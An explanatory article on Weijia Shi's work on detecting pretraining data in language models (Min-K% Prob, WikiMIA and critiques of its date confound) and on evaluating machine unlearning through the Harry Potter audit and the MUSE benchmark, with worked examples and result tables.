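# Weijia Shi on detecting pretraining data and evaluating machine unlearning

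## Weijia Shi's research and the problem of undisclosed training data

Weijia Shi is a computer scientist who works on language models, which write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Much of her best-known research concerns the text these models learn from. She co-led a project on whether an outsider can tell from a trained model if its developer used a particular text in training. That project produced Min-K% Prob, a detection method, and WikiMIA, a benchmark for testing such methods. She also co-led a project on whether anyone can remove a text's influence after training without rebuilding the model. It produced MUSE, a benchmark for checking whether a model has really lost what its developer tried to remove. More recently, she has studied how to build models whose data stays separable from the start.

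Shi studied computer science and mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to dated entries on her older homepage, she was at the University of Pennsylvania in the summer of 2019, at the University of Washington from September 2020, and at Meta from June 2022 to September 2024. Her later homepage also lists a visiting position at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. She completed her PhD at Washington in 2026, supervised by Luke Zettlemoyer and Noah A. Smith. In her dissertation, *Breaking the Language Model Monolith*, Shi (2026) traces the difficulty of detecting and removing training data to developers' habit of training one very large model on all the data they can collect, then using it for everything.

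### How training text leaves a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the spring 2025 guest lecture *Beyond Monolithic Language Models*, Shi uses the opening "Steve Jobs was the CEO of", with Apple, Microsoft and Google among the candidates. To use invented numbers, a model might give Apple a probability of 0.80, Microsoft 0.05 and Google 0.03, and spread the rest over all other tokens. It computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than looking up an entry for Steve Jobs. Training adjusts the parameters, passage after passage, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Pretraining is the first and largest round of this process, and pretraining data is the text that developers use for it.

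The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Such products become vanishingly small, so researchers add logarithms instead and divide by the number of tokens $n$, which makes long and short texts comparable:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 0.80 contributes about −0.22 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 contributes about −3.00. A few badly predicted tokens can therefore greatly lower the average of an otherwise predictable text.

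Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar and widely repeated facts. But sometimes a model memorizes a specific passage, meaning that when given the first few words, it produces the rest verbatim. In the lecture, Shi gives the example of the prompt "My SSN is", which a model completes with somebody's Social Security number. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated memorization in 2021 by using targeted prompts to extract verbatim training text from large language models. Shi notes that later researchers have studied how memorization depends on the model's size, the passage's length and the number of times the passage occurs in the data.

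The dissertation also uses "memorization" in a weaker sense, to mean a statistical trace that makes a text somewhat more probable than it would have been without training on it. A model can carry a trace of a novel and still be unable to recite a page of it. It can also answer questions about the plot without any training on the novel, because reviews and encyclopedia articles describe the plot too. Evidence that a developer used a book is therefore not evidence that the model will reproduce it, and a correct answer about the book is weak evidence that the developer used it or that the model will reproduce it.

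### Membership inference and the AUC

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it is trained on, so the crudest test computes the average log-probability of a text's tokens and classifies the text as a member if that average is above a threshold.

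The problem with this is that some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard legal disclaimer will score high even in a model that never trained on that copy of it, while a memoir full of unusual surnames may score low in a model that did train on it. Reza Shokri and colleagues, who introduced membership inference in 2017 for models that sort inputs into classes, handled the problem with "shadow" models built to mimic the target. They chose the shadow models' training data themselves, so they knew which examples were members and could learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues proposed a related method, which compares a text's likelihood under the target model with its likelihood under reference models. The disclaimer then no longer looks suspicious, because every model predicts it well.

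Both methods need reference models trained on data similar to the target model's. Shi points out that an outsider does not know what data a large language model was trained on and could not afford to train a comparable model anyway. Min-K% Prob is designed to work without a reference model.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, three members might have average log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.9 and −2.6, and three non-members −1.7, −2.4 and −3.1. The first member scores above all three non-members, the second above two and the third above one. The member therefore scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. Shi also reports an AUC of 0.67 for this simple score on WikiMIA,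 averaged over five language models and over original and paraphrased texts.

An AUC of 0.67 is worse than it sounds for anyone who wants to make an accusation. With a threshold of −2.0, the toy detector catches two of the three members and wrongly flags one of the three non-members. Raising the threshold to −1.5 removes the false alarm but also misses one of the two members it had caught. The AUC combines performance across all thresholds, but an author who suspects that their book was used needs a single threshold at which false accusations are rare. The AUC also doesn't account for how common members are among the suspected texts. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, and a detector catches two-thirds of members and flags a third of non-members, only about one in fifty flagged texts will be a member.

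### Why developers' silence matters

A searchable copy of the training data would settle most questions about whether it included a particular text, without statistical tests, but developers rarely provide one. Shi writes that as training collections grew to trillions of tokens, developers became less willing to disclose their contents or sources. She argues that a collection of that size gathered from the open web will almost certainly contain personal information and copyrighted work.

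Authors and publishers who suspect that a model was trained on their work cannot check. A model that imitates a novelist's style might have learned it from the novels, or from excerpts and imitations. Without knowing which, a rights-holder can hardly negotiate a licence or ask for removal. People whose personal details appear in the data are worse off, since they may have no reason to suspect anything. Shi's examples of such data include personal emails, medical records and private conversations. These people never offered their words for publication, and she sees no practical way for them to find out whether a developer used their data, trace its effect on a model or have it removed.

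People who run benchmarks face a different problem, contamination. A benchmark is a set of test questions, and its scores are meaningful only if the model has not seen the questions before. If a web crawl collected the questions and answers for the training data, a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. Without access to that data, neither the evaluator nor the public can tell which.

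Nondisclosure also hinders the research meant to compensate for it. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need texts that they already know were or were not in the training data. When a company does not disclose its training data, nobody outside the company has this information. WikiMIA uses the dates of events as a substitute, a method that later drew serious objections.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

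Deleting a file from the training collection does not change a model that has already learned from it. Each passage adjusted parameters that millions of other passages also adjusted, and no subset of them was adjusted by that passage alone. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set.

Exact unlearning means discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on everything except the forget set, so the removed text has no influence on the new model. This is extremely expensive, because a developer would have to repeat a training run over trillions of tokens for each removal request.

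Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to reach a result similar to retraining with less computation. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set by adjusting the parameters to lower the probability of those passages. Other methods fine-tune the model on replacement text, or estimate the change in parameters that the unwanted data caused and subtract it. None of these methods provides the guarantee that retraining does, so researchers have to test the outcome, and the natural standard is a model retrained without the forget set. That model would still assign fairly high probability to much of the forget set, because much of it is ordinary English. Driving the probability of those passages as low as possible would therefore produce a model that differs from the retrained one.

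### The case against the monolith

Shi calls today's language models "monolithic" because they store everything they have learned in a single set of parameters. She attributes three problems to this. First, the models' knowledge goes stale after training and updating it requires expensive retraining, and because that knowledge is spread so diffusely, the models also make factual errors. Second, private and copyrighted text is mixed in with everything else and is very hard to remove. Third, outputs are hard to trace back to the data behind them. She considers these limits structural and thinks larger models will not overcome them.

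Her remedy is modularity, which means building a system from parts that people can develop, inspect, replace or switch off separately. Shi (2026), in a talk also titled *Breaking the Language Model Monolith*, distinguishes external from internal modularity. External modularity keeps knowledge outside the model, for instance in a searchable store of documents that the model consults as it answers, so an operator can correct or delete a document without changing the parameters. REPLUG is a method for adding such a store to a model that outsiders cannot modify. Internal modularity divides the model itself into components that learn from different collections of data, as in FlexOlmo.

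In the 2025 lecture, under the heading "Models with Data Provenance", Shi proposes models whose components learn from data of different origins, with the data's licences and categories recorded. An operator could then deactivate a component to meet a copyright complaint or withdraw private data. This control over which data a deployed model draws on would also serve what she calls safe deployment, and her two examples are detecting toxic content and school education. A component trained on toxic text could help detect toxic content but be unwelcome in a school.

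The argument is strongest on removal. If a document or component is the only place where certain data had any effect, deleting it removes the data without any approximation. But this requires someone to identify the sensitive data before training, keep it separate, and make sure that no copies enter the shared part of the system. Any data the shared part absorbed is as hard to remove as before.

The case is weaker on disclosure. Shi groups together two kinds of opacity, the difficulty of tracing an output to its sources and the inability of data owners to verify whether a developer used their work. Architecture has a lot to do with tracing, but verification depends largely on what a company chooses to publish. One developer could release the full data list of a monolithic model, while another could build a modular model and not disclose what went into each part. Data owners would still need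 detection methods in the second case.

### Other work

Several of Shi's other projects fit the same programme. She was first author of kNN-Prompt, which retrieves similar stored text to help a model do tasks without worked examples, and of In-Context Pretraining, which places related documents next to each other in the training sequence. She and Hongjin Su led INSTRUCTOR, a model that turns text into numerical representations suited to a stated task and that has been downloaded 10 million times, according to Shi's homepage. With Xiaochuang Han, she led *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, a study of how to optimize prompts while keeping them readable, and LMFusion, which adds image components to a language model but freezes its original parameters so that its performance on text does not change.

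Yushi Hu and Shi led Visual Sketchpad, which lets a model draw on an image as it reasons, for example by adding an auxiliary line to a geometry problem. Shi reports that the drawings raised the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on mathematical tasks by 12.7 percentage points. She was also a co-author on two projects led by Shangbin Feng. Knowledge Card fills gaps in a model's knowledge by plugging in smaller specialized models, and "Don't Hallucinate, Abstain" uses several models together to identify questions that a model should decline to answer.

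## Detecting training text: Min-K% Prob, WikiMIA and the objections to them

The simplest detection score, the average log-probability of a text's tokens, gives every token the same weight. Most tokens reveal little about whether the text was in the training data, since a model will give "of" a high probability after "in front" either way. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed scoring a text only by the tokens that the model predicts worst. They hypothesized that an unseen text usually contains a few outliers, such as an unexpected adjective, to which the model assigns very low probability. A text from the training data should contain fewer of them, because training has raised the probability of those tokens.

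### The Min-K% Prob score

To compute the score, a user runs the text through the model and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The user then picks out the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

$$\text{Min-K\% Prob}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected tokens and $|S|$ is their number. A score closer to zero points to membership.

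Take the ten-token sentence "The mayor opened the new bridge on a foggy Tuesday", with these invented probabilities:

| The | mayor | opened | the | new | bridge | on | a | foggy | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

With k = 20, $S$ contains two tokens, "foggy" and "mayor". Their log-probabilities are −6.91 and −3.91, so the score is −5.41. The average over all ten tokens is −2.74. If training on the sentence had raised the probability of "foggy" from 0.001 to 0.01 and changed nothing else, the Min-K% Prob score would be −4.26, a rise of 1.15, while the ordinary average would rise by only 0.23. The change counts five times as much because the method averages over two tokens rather than ten. But differences unrelated to training also count for more, so only experiments can show whether the score separates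 members from non-members any better than the ordinary average does.

Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on a model from Meta's openly released LLaMA family and settled on 20. The exact choice matters little, since Shi reports that the AUC changes by only about 0.01 for k between 15 and 30.

Min-K% Prob corrects for how predictable a text is by discarding the tokens that are easy for every model to predict and using the rest, so it doesn't need a reference model. It takes little compute, since one pass through the target model is enough, and the user doesn't need to know anything about the training data. The user does need the model's probability for each token in the text, and Kwak and Kim (2026) point out in *Gap-K%* that this rules out models whose developers don't expose those probabilities.

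Discarding easy tokens doesn't fully correct for difficulty either. In *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) construct an example with an unseen sentence made of common words such as "boys" and "great", and a training sentence containing "erudite" and "conundrum". Even the worst-predicted tokens of the unseen sentence are fairly probable, so it scores −0.88 while the training sentence scores −2.94, and Min-K% Prob wrongly ranks the unseen sentence as more likely to be training text. To correct for this, they take into account how often each token occurs in a large public collection of text.

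### WikiMIA and the first results

Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA, their benchmark that uses dates to infer whether a text was in a model's training data. They collected 394 Wikipedia articles about events from after January 1, 2023, too recent for the models they tested to have trained on. They then randomly picked 394 event articles from those on Wikipedia before 2017, leaving out lists and timelines with little running text. The newer articles are almost certainly non-members, while the older ones are inferred to be members because developers routinely include a copy of Wikipedia in pretraining data.

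Shi and colleagues cut the articles to 32, 64, 128 and 256 words and tested each length separately. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts, to see whether a detector could still recognize them. By Zhang and colleagues' count, WikiMIA has 776 examples of 32 words but only 82 of 256 words, few enough that chance can move an AUC by 0.05 or more.

Across five models with 2.8 billion to 66 billion parameters, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72. The best earlier method, the simple average, had 0.67. The paper lists it as perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order. The 7.4% improvement in the abstract is therefore relative, and the absolute gain is about 0.05. Detection worked better with larger models and longer texts. On LLaMA-65B, Shi reports an AUC of 0.61 for texts of fewer than 50 tokens and 0.76 for texts of 200 or more.

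### The date problem

The members in WikiMIA describe old events and the non-members describe new ones, a distribution shift that exists whether or not a model trained on the texts. A model from 2022 will assign low probability to the names and circumstances of a 2023 event. It will assign higher probability to a Wikipedia article about an old event if newspapers and other websites described that event, even if the article itself was never in the training data. A high AUC may therefore mean that the score separates old topics from new ones rather than seen texts from unseen ones.

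Someone could even do well on WikiMIA without access to a model, for example by labeling every text that mentions 2023 a non-member. In 2024, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed that "blind baselines", classifiers that use only the text, beat published membership inference methods on benchmarks of this kind.

The paraphrase results fit the same explanation. Averaged over the five models, Min-K% Prob's AUC drops only from 0.72 to 0.71 when ChatGPT rewords the texts. Rewording replaces much of the wording a model could have memorized, but it doesn't change the date or the subject. Training may leave a trace that survives rewording, but the AUC would also change little if Min-K% Prob were detecting the texts' age.

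A fairer test takes members and non-members from the same source and period. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues, including Shi, built such a test, MIMIR, from the Pile, a public collection of text with a separate test portion that developers leave out of training. MIMIR's members come from the training portion and its non-members from the test portion of the same source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. Kwak and Kim report results on both benchmarks for Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Min-K% Prob has an AUC of 0.71 on WikiMIA's 128-word texts but only 0.54 on MIMIR's Wikipedia articles, which are of similar length. Its advantage over the plain average log-probability shrinks from 0.05 to less than 0.01. Most of its apparent success on WikiMIA seems to have come from the difference between old and new articles.

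One reply is that matched data makes the test too hard. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, note that an unseen text can overlap substantially with the training data. If two articles quote the same speech and only one is in the data, the other counts as a non-member even though the model was trained on part of it. Such overlap probably lowers scores on MIMIR. But real disputes will involve texts like these too, so a usable detector has to handle them.

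The low scores might also be due to weak attacks, rather than to training text leaving little trace in the model. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested this with stronger attacks, for which they trained their own reference models. These attacks did better than chance, but their success was still limited.

In her dissertation, Shi discusses several limitations of the work, including WikiMIA's restriction to Wikipedia-style text and the method's weakness on paraphrased or translated material, but she doesn't include the date difference. She treats the dates as a strength because they guarantee that the non-members are unseen. This is correct, but accurate labels don't help much for testing a detection method when a text's age predicts them just as well.

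### GPT-3 and the Books3 collection

Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% Prob to test whether text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, had been trained on copyrighted books. To set a threshold, they took 50 books that earlier research had found ChatGPT had memorized and 50 books first published in 2023, and drew 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book. Min-K% Prob separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.84 for perplexity. They chose the threshold that classified the most excerpts correctly and applied it to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a part of the Pile, again taking 100 excerpts from each. In nearly 90% of these books, the method flagged more than half of the excerpts as training text. It flagged every excerpt from some books, including David Guterson's *Our Lady of the Forest*.

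Random error cannot explain rates this high. If the scores of the two groups used to set the threshold follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 implies that the best threshold misclassifies about a fifth of the excerpts, well short of half. But a systematic error could explain the rates, because the threshold separates older books from brand-new ones, and the books in Books3 are all older. The study has no control group of older books that OpenAI definitely did not use, so nobody knows how often such books would score above the threshold.

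The finding makes it plausible that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on many of these books, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of how much of each book was in the training data. The paper cautiously concludes that GPT-3 models "may have been trained on copyrighted books". In her dissertation, Shi calls the result direct evidence that a commercial model memorized copyrighted books, which is a stronger claim than this design can support.

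OpenAI had retired text-davinci-003, so Zhang and colleagues could not repeat the test on it. They instead used another OpenAI model, davinci-002, with BookMIA, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues had built from older and newer books. Min-K% Prob's AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.88 in the earlier test. The age difference between the books doesn't depend on the model, so age alone may not explain the earlier score. Text-davinci-003 may have memorized more, or OpenAI's later adjustments to it may have changed its probabilities. In either case, the method's success on one model doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

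### Planted benchmark questions

A further experiment avoids the date problem, because Shi and colleagues chose which examples the model was trained on. They inserted 200 examples from each of four benchmark datasets into 27 million tokens of text, and held back another 200 from each dataset for comparison. They then continued pretraining LLaMA-7B for one pass through the text. Min-K% Prob distinguished inserted from held-back examples with an average AUC of 0.86, ranging from 0.74 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to 0.98 on IMDB film reviews.

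This is the paper's cleanest evidence that training on a text changes its score. It's much weaker evidence for scoring only the worst-predicted tokens, since perplexity reached 0.84 on the same task.

The conditions also favoured detection. The model saw the examples in a short final run, whereas in ordinary pretraining billions or trillions of other tokens may follow them. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each passage changes the parameters, had a large effect. When the researchers cut it tenfold, the average AUC on the four datasets fell to 0.64. Examples repeated more often in the training text were easier to detect.

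The effect of corpus size depended on what the researchers planted in the corpus. Benchmark questions became easier to detect as the researchers added more web text. They suggest that the questions then stood out more, and that models memorize such outliers well. When they planted news articles among other news articles from the same month, detection became harder as the corpus grew. An ordinary article in a web crawl resembles the second case, so the method is probably more promising for detecting benchmark contamination than for finding a single news story or blog post.

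Ke and colleagues ran a similar control with 111 recent WikiMIA articles that GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from 2021, could not have seen. They split the articles at random and trained the model on one half. Before training, the average log-probabilities of the two halves differed by only 0.04. The difference grew to 0.94 after eight passes and 2.6 after sixteen. Repeated training clearly affects the log-probabilities, but in pretraining a model typically sees a document only once, unless the data contains copies.

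### Later methods on matched data

Several later methods keep the focus on badly predicted tokens but also take into account what else the model considered likely. Min-K%++, by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, compares a token's log-probability with the model's average over the whole vocabulary at that position and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Kwak and Kim's Gap-K% measures how far the actual token falls below the model's first choice. A confident wrong guess therefore counts heavily against membership. Gap-K% also averages over neighbouring tokens before selecting the lowest scores, because traces of memorization tend to extend over phrases. Kwak and Kim report these AUCs for Pythia-12B:

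| Method | WikiMIA, 128 words | MIMIR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.658 | 0.535 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.707 | 0.542 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.718 | 0.579 |
| Gap-K% | 0.750 | 0.586 |

Gap-K% improves on Min-K% Prob by about 0.04 on both benchmarks, so its gain doesn't depend on the dates. But an AUC of 0.586 is still close to guessing. Its AUC of 0.84 on the newer Llama 3.1 8B doesn't answer the objection, because that figure comes from an updated version of WikiMIA.

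Ke and colleagues introduced another method, Energy Transfer Detection (ETD), in September 2026. It adjusts each token's score for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the next token, and counts only the first occurrence of each token. It averages 0.70 on WikiMIA's original texts and 0.60 on MIMIR. On MIMIR with Pythia-12B, it scores 0.87 on GitHub code but only 0.59 on Wikipedia and 0.55 on general web pages. It also scores 0.80 on GitHub code with Pythia-160M, a much smaller model with less capacity to memorize, so the high GitHub scores may reflect some other difference between the code in the training data and the code outside it, rather than memorization.

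ETD identifies few members at a threshold strict enough for accusations. With Pythia-12B, when it wrongly flags 5% of the non-members among MIMIR's Wikipedia articles, it correctly flags 12% of the members, compared with 5% for random flagging.

Training text may be easier to detect in larger models. On MIMIR's Wikipedia articles, Gap-K%'s score rises from 0.49 with Pythia-160M to 0.59 with Pythia-12B. Kwak and Kim did not test models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so it's unclear how far the trend continues.

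### Using detection, and the alternative of disclosure

Shi writes that the Open LM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, added contamination checks based on this work. Screening is a reasonable use for an imperfect detector, because a false alarm need only lead to a closer look. Researchers also use Min-K% Prob to check whether unlearning has worked, including in MUSE.

OpenAI and Nvidia were already facing lawsuits over training data when Zhang and colleagues published their method in 2024. A copyright claimant who relied on a detector would also have to show how often it flags works that the developer did not use. Jie Zhang, Das, Gautam Kamath and Tramèr argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders generally cannot establish this rate, because they lack texts that were not used in training but could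 just as well have been.

Data owners who plan ahead can create the missing comparison. Someone creating a benchmark could write 1,000 questions, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the rest private. If a model consistently gave the published questions higher scores, differences in date or style could not explain the gap. Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed a related approach in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). It combines weak signals from many texts and compares a suspect collection with unseen texts from the same source. A novelist who has published everything they wrote would have no unseen texts for this comparison.

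Developers could disclose what they trained on instead of leaving outsiders to infer it. Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme argued in 2023 that developers should release, along with their models, tools for checking whether a text is in the training data, though Shi and colleagues noted that few did so. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary that named Books3 would be better evidence about the books in it than any detection score. But a summary need not list every work, and a person whose private emails ended up in a web crawl would probably not learn about it from a summary.

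## Testing whether unlearning works: the Harry Potter audit, MUSE and later studies

A data owner who learns that a developer used their text may ask for its removal, and someone then has to check whether the removal worked. An early test case was LLaMA2-7B-WhoIsHarryPotter, which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich released in 2023. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model to predict generic alternatives to tokens specific to the Harry Potter books.

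### The Harry Potter audit

Shi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to look for text from the books that the unlearned model had retained. They cut the first four novels into about 1,000 passages of 512 words and scored each passage under the original model and the unlearned one. Successful unlearning should have changed the score, so they called a passage suspicious if the ratio of its two scores was between 1/1.15 and 1.15. They found 188 suspicious passages with Min-K% Prob and none when they used perplexity in the same way.

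They then gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each suspicious passage, sampled 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 rate their similarity to the original from 1 to 5. Ten passages reached a rating of 4 or more. The paper reports this as 5.3% of completions, but ten is 5.3% of the 188 passages, so the percentage appears to refer to passages rather than to the 3,760 continuations.

GPT-4 wrote 1,000 questions about the series for a second test, and the same ratio rule selected 103 of them. The unlearned model's answers to these 103 questions contained on average 23% of the words in GPT-4's reference answers, compared with 10% for the remaining questions. Some answers gave the correct fact but attributed it to a different source. When asked what guards the vaults at Gringotts, the model correctly named a dragon but placed it in the "Harry Roper" series by T.L. Knighton.

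The audit compares the same text under two models, so a difference in dates can't explain its results. But it doesn't include a model that never trained on the books. A passage's score may stay the same because the passage is ordinary prose, and a model can learn about Gringotts from film reviews. The audit is good evidence that the model retained a lot of information about Harry Potter after unlearning, but it can't show how much of that information a model trained without the novels would have had.

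### How MUSE works

Shi's next project on unlearning, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), supplied this comparison. She led it jointly with Jaechan Lee and Yangsibo Huang, and the order of their names differs between versions. *MUSE* starts with a 7-billion-parameter model that has not seen the relevant texts and fine-tunes two copies. One copy, the target model, trains on both the forget set and the retain set, while the other, the retrained model, trains only on the retain set. Each unlearning method starts from the target model, and the retrained model is the standard for judging the result.

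They do this for two collections, one of news and one of books. The news collection consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, split at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a holdout set that neither model is trained on. The base model is LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta released before the articles appeared. In the books collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan-written encyclopedia about them. The base model comes from Shi's In-Context Pretraining project, whose training data did not include the novels.

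Three of MUSE's six criteria represent the interests of data owners. The model should not continue a passage from the forget set word for word, answer questions about the set's content, or reveal that the set was in the training data. The other three represent the interests of the company running the model, which wants the model to keep answering questions about the retain set, including after large removal requests and after several requests in a row.

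Lee and colleagues score continuations and answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the true text. Even the retrained model scores 20.8 for continuations and 33.1 for answers on the news forget set, so zero is not the right target.

### Four families of methods

Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set, has no natural stopping point. It keeps pushing a passage's probability down even when it is already tiny. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the probability falls. It minimizes

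$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(x)}{f_{\text{target}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a passage from the forget set, $f_\theta(x)$ and $f_{\text{target}}(x)$ are its probabilities under the changing model and the target model, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the value in MUSE, the push has weakened to a fifth of that once the passage's log-probability has fallen by 22.

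To unlearn with task vectors, the developer trains the target model further on the forget set until it overfits, records how each parameter changed, and moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. MUSE's version of Who's Harry Potter also uses an overfitted model, but it adjusts the target model's probabilities as it answers, without changing its parameters. It subtracts the difference between the two models' probabilities from the target model's. If the target model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the overfitted model gives it 0.6, subtracting the full difference leaves 0.2.

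Gradient ascent and NPO can damage everything else the model knows, so Lee and colleagues also combine each method with each of two regularizers in turn. One regularizer continues ordinary training on retained text. The other penalizes the model when its predictions on retained text differ from the target model's. Including the versions without regularizers, this makes six methods, and task vectors and Who's Harry Potter bring the total to eight.

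### Measuring leakage

PrivLeak measures how far an unlearned model still reveals that the forget set was in its training data:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}}) - \text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}$$

Both AUCs come from using Min-K% Prob to separate the forget set from the holdout set. They are reversed relative to the detection AUCs because the *MUSE* code treats the forget set as the non-members, as Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in its notes. Each AUC is therefore the chance that a random holdout article scores above a random forget-set article. By default, the code scores the least likely 40% of tokens rather than 20%.

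On the news data, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, close to random guessing. The target model has a PrivLeak of −99.8%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.001. Nearly every forget-set article scores above nearly every holdout article, so anyone running the test could tell which articles the model had trained on. Successful unlearning would bring the AUC back to 0.47 and PrivLeak to zero. Lee and colleagues accept any PrivLeak between −5% and 5%.

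Gradient ascent with continued training on retained text overshoots, so the model assigns the forget-set articles much lower probabilities than articles it has never seen. The method's PrivLeak is 108.1%, so its AUC is 0.47 × 2.081, or about 0.98. Ordinary training would not produce such a large gap between two sets of BBC articles, so the low probabilities identify the articles that somebody tried to remove. Lee and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on patients' records. If it assigns one patient's record an abnormally low probability, an attacker can infer that the record was once in the training data, and perhaps that the patient has the disease.

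### What the results show

These are the news results for the two reference models and six of the eight methods. Good unlearning would match the retrained model's row.

| Model | Verbatim text, forget set | Answers, forget set | PrivLeak (%) | Answers, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
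| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + prediction penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Plain gradient ascent has the best leakage score, but only because it destroys the model, which could no longer answer questions about anything after one pass over the forget set. An attacker has little to compare when a model predicts all text equally badly. The good score also did not replicate when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran the method on the same data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, they report a PrivLeak of 40.4%.

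The regularizers preserve some of the model's usefulness but make it forget less. Adding the prediction penalty to gradient ascent keeps the score on the retain set at 44.8, but leaves most of the knowledge in place and barely reduces leakage. NPO with continued training on retained text almost eliminates verbatim recall, but the model still answers questions about the articles it was meant to forget much better than the retrained model does.

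On the Harry Potter books, Who's Harry Potter cuts verbatim recall from 99.8 to 18.0, near the retrained model's 14.3, and still scores 63.6 on the retain set. That might be acceptable to a publisher worried only about copying. But the method lowers the score on questions about the novels only from 59.4 to 55.7, and its PrivLeak is 56.5%.

In Lee and colleagues' table, task vectors barely reduce verbatim recall, from 58.4 to 57.2 on news and from 99.8 to 99.7 on the books, and the retain-set score on news rises slightly. Yet they write that task vectors are especially effective at removing memorization and sharply reduce the model's usefulness. Shi repeats the claim about effectiveness in her 2026 dissertation, next to the same table. An appendix to the dissertation gives quite different figures, including a verbatim score of 11.3 for task vectors on news and a PrivLeak of −2.5% for NPO with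 retain training. The main table looks more reliable, at least on the NPO result, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues got 107.2% when they repeated that test.

Lee and colleagues tested larger requests by expanding the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and repeated requests by splitting the larger set into four parts and removing them one after another. Gradient ascent, NPO and their regularized versions generally left the model less useful as the requests grew or accumulated. These tests measured only usefulness, so they don't show whether text removed in the first round stayed removed after the fourth.

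### How far the results reach

MUSE's models are small by current standards, and Lee and colleagues added the forget set in an unusual way, by fine-tuning on it for five passes at the very end of training. A text that appeared once in the middle of pretraining would probably be memorized less strongly, but be more entangled with everything the model learned afterwards. It's unclear whether that would make it easier or harder to remove.

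The objection that Min-K% Prob may separate old texts from new ones, rather than seen from unseen, hardly affects the news results. The articles come from one source and period and were split at random, and the method's AUC is 0.47, about chance, on the retrained model, which was trained on neither set. The near-perfect detection on the target model therefore reflects training on the articles, though the repeated fine-tuning makes detection easier.

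The results for the books are harder to interpret. The target model recites the novels almost perfectly, yet its PrivLeak is only −57.5%, so its AUC is 42.5% of the retrained model's. If the target model's AUC is close to 0, as expected for memorized text, then so is the retrained model's, and the score separates the two sets even without training on the novels. If the target model's AUC is well above 0, some unseen passages score higher than memorized ones. Either way, something other than training seems to affect the scores, and comparing with the retrained model only partly corrects for this.

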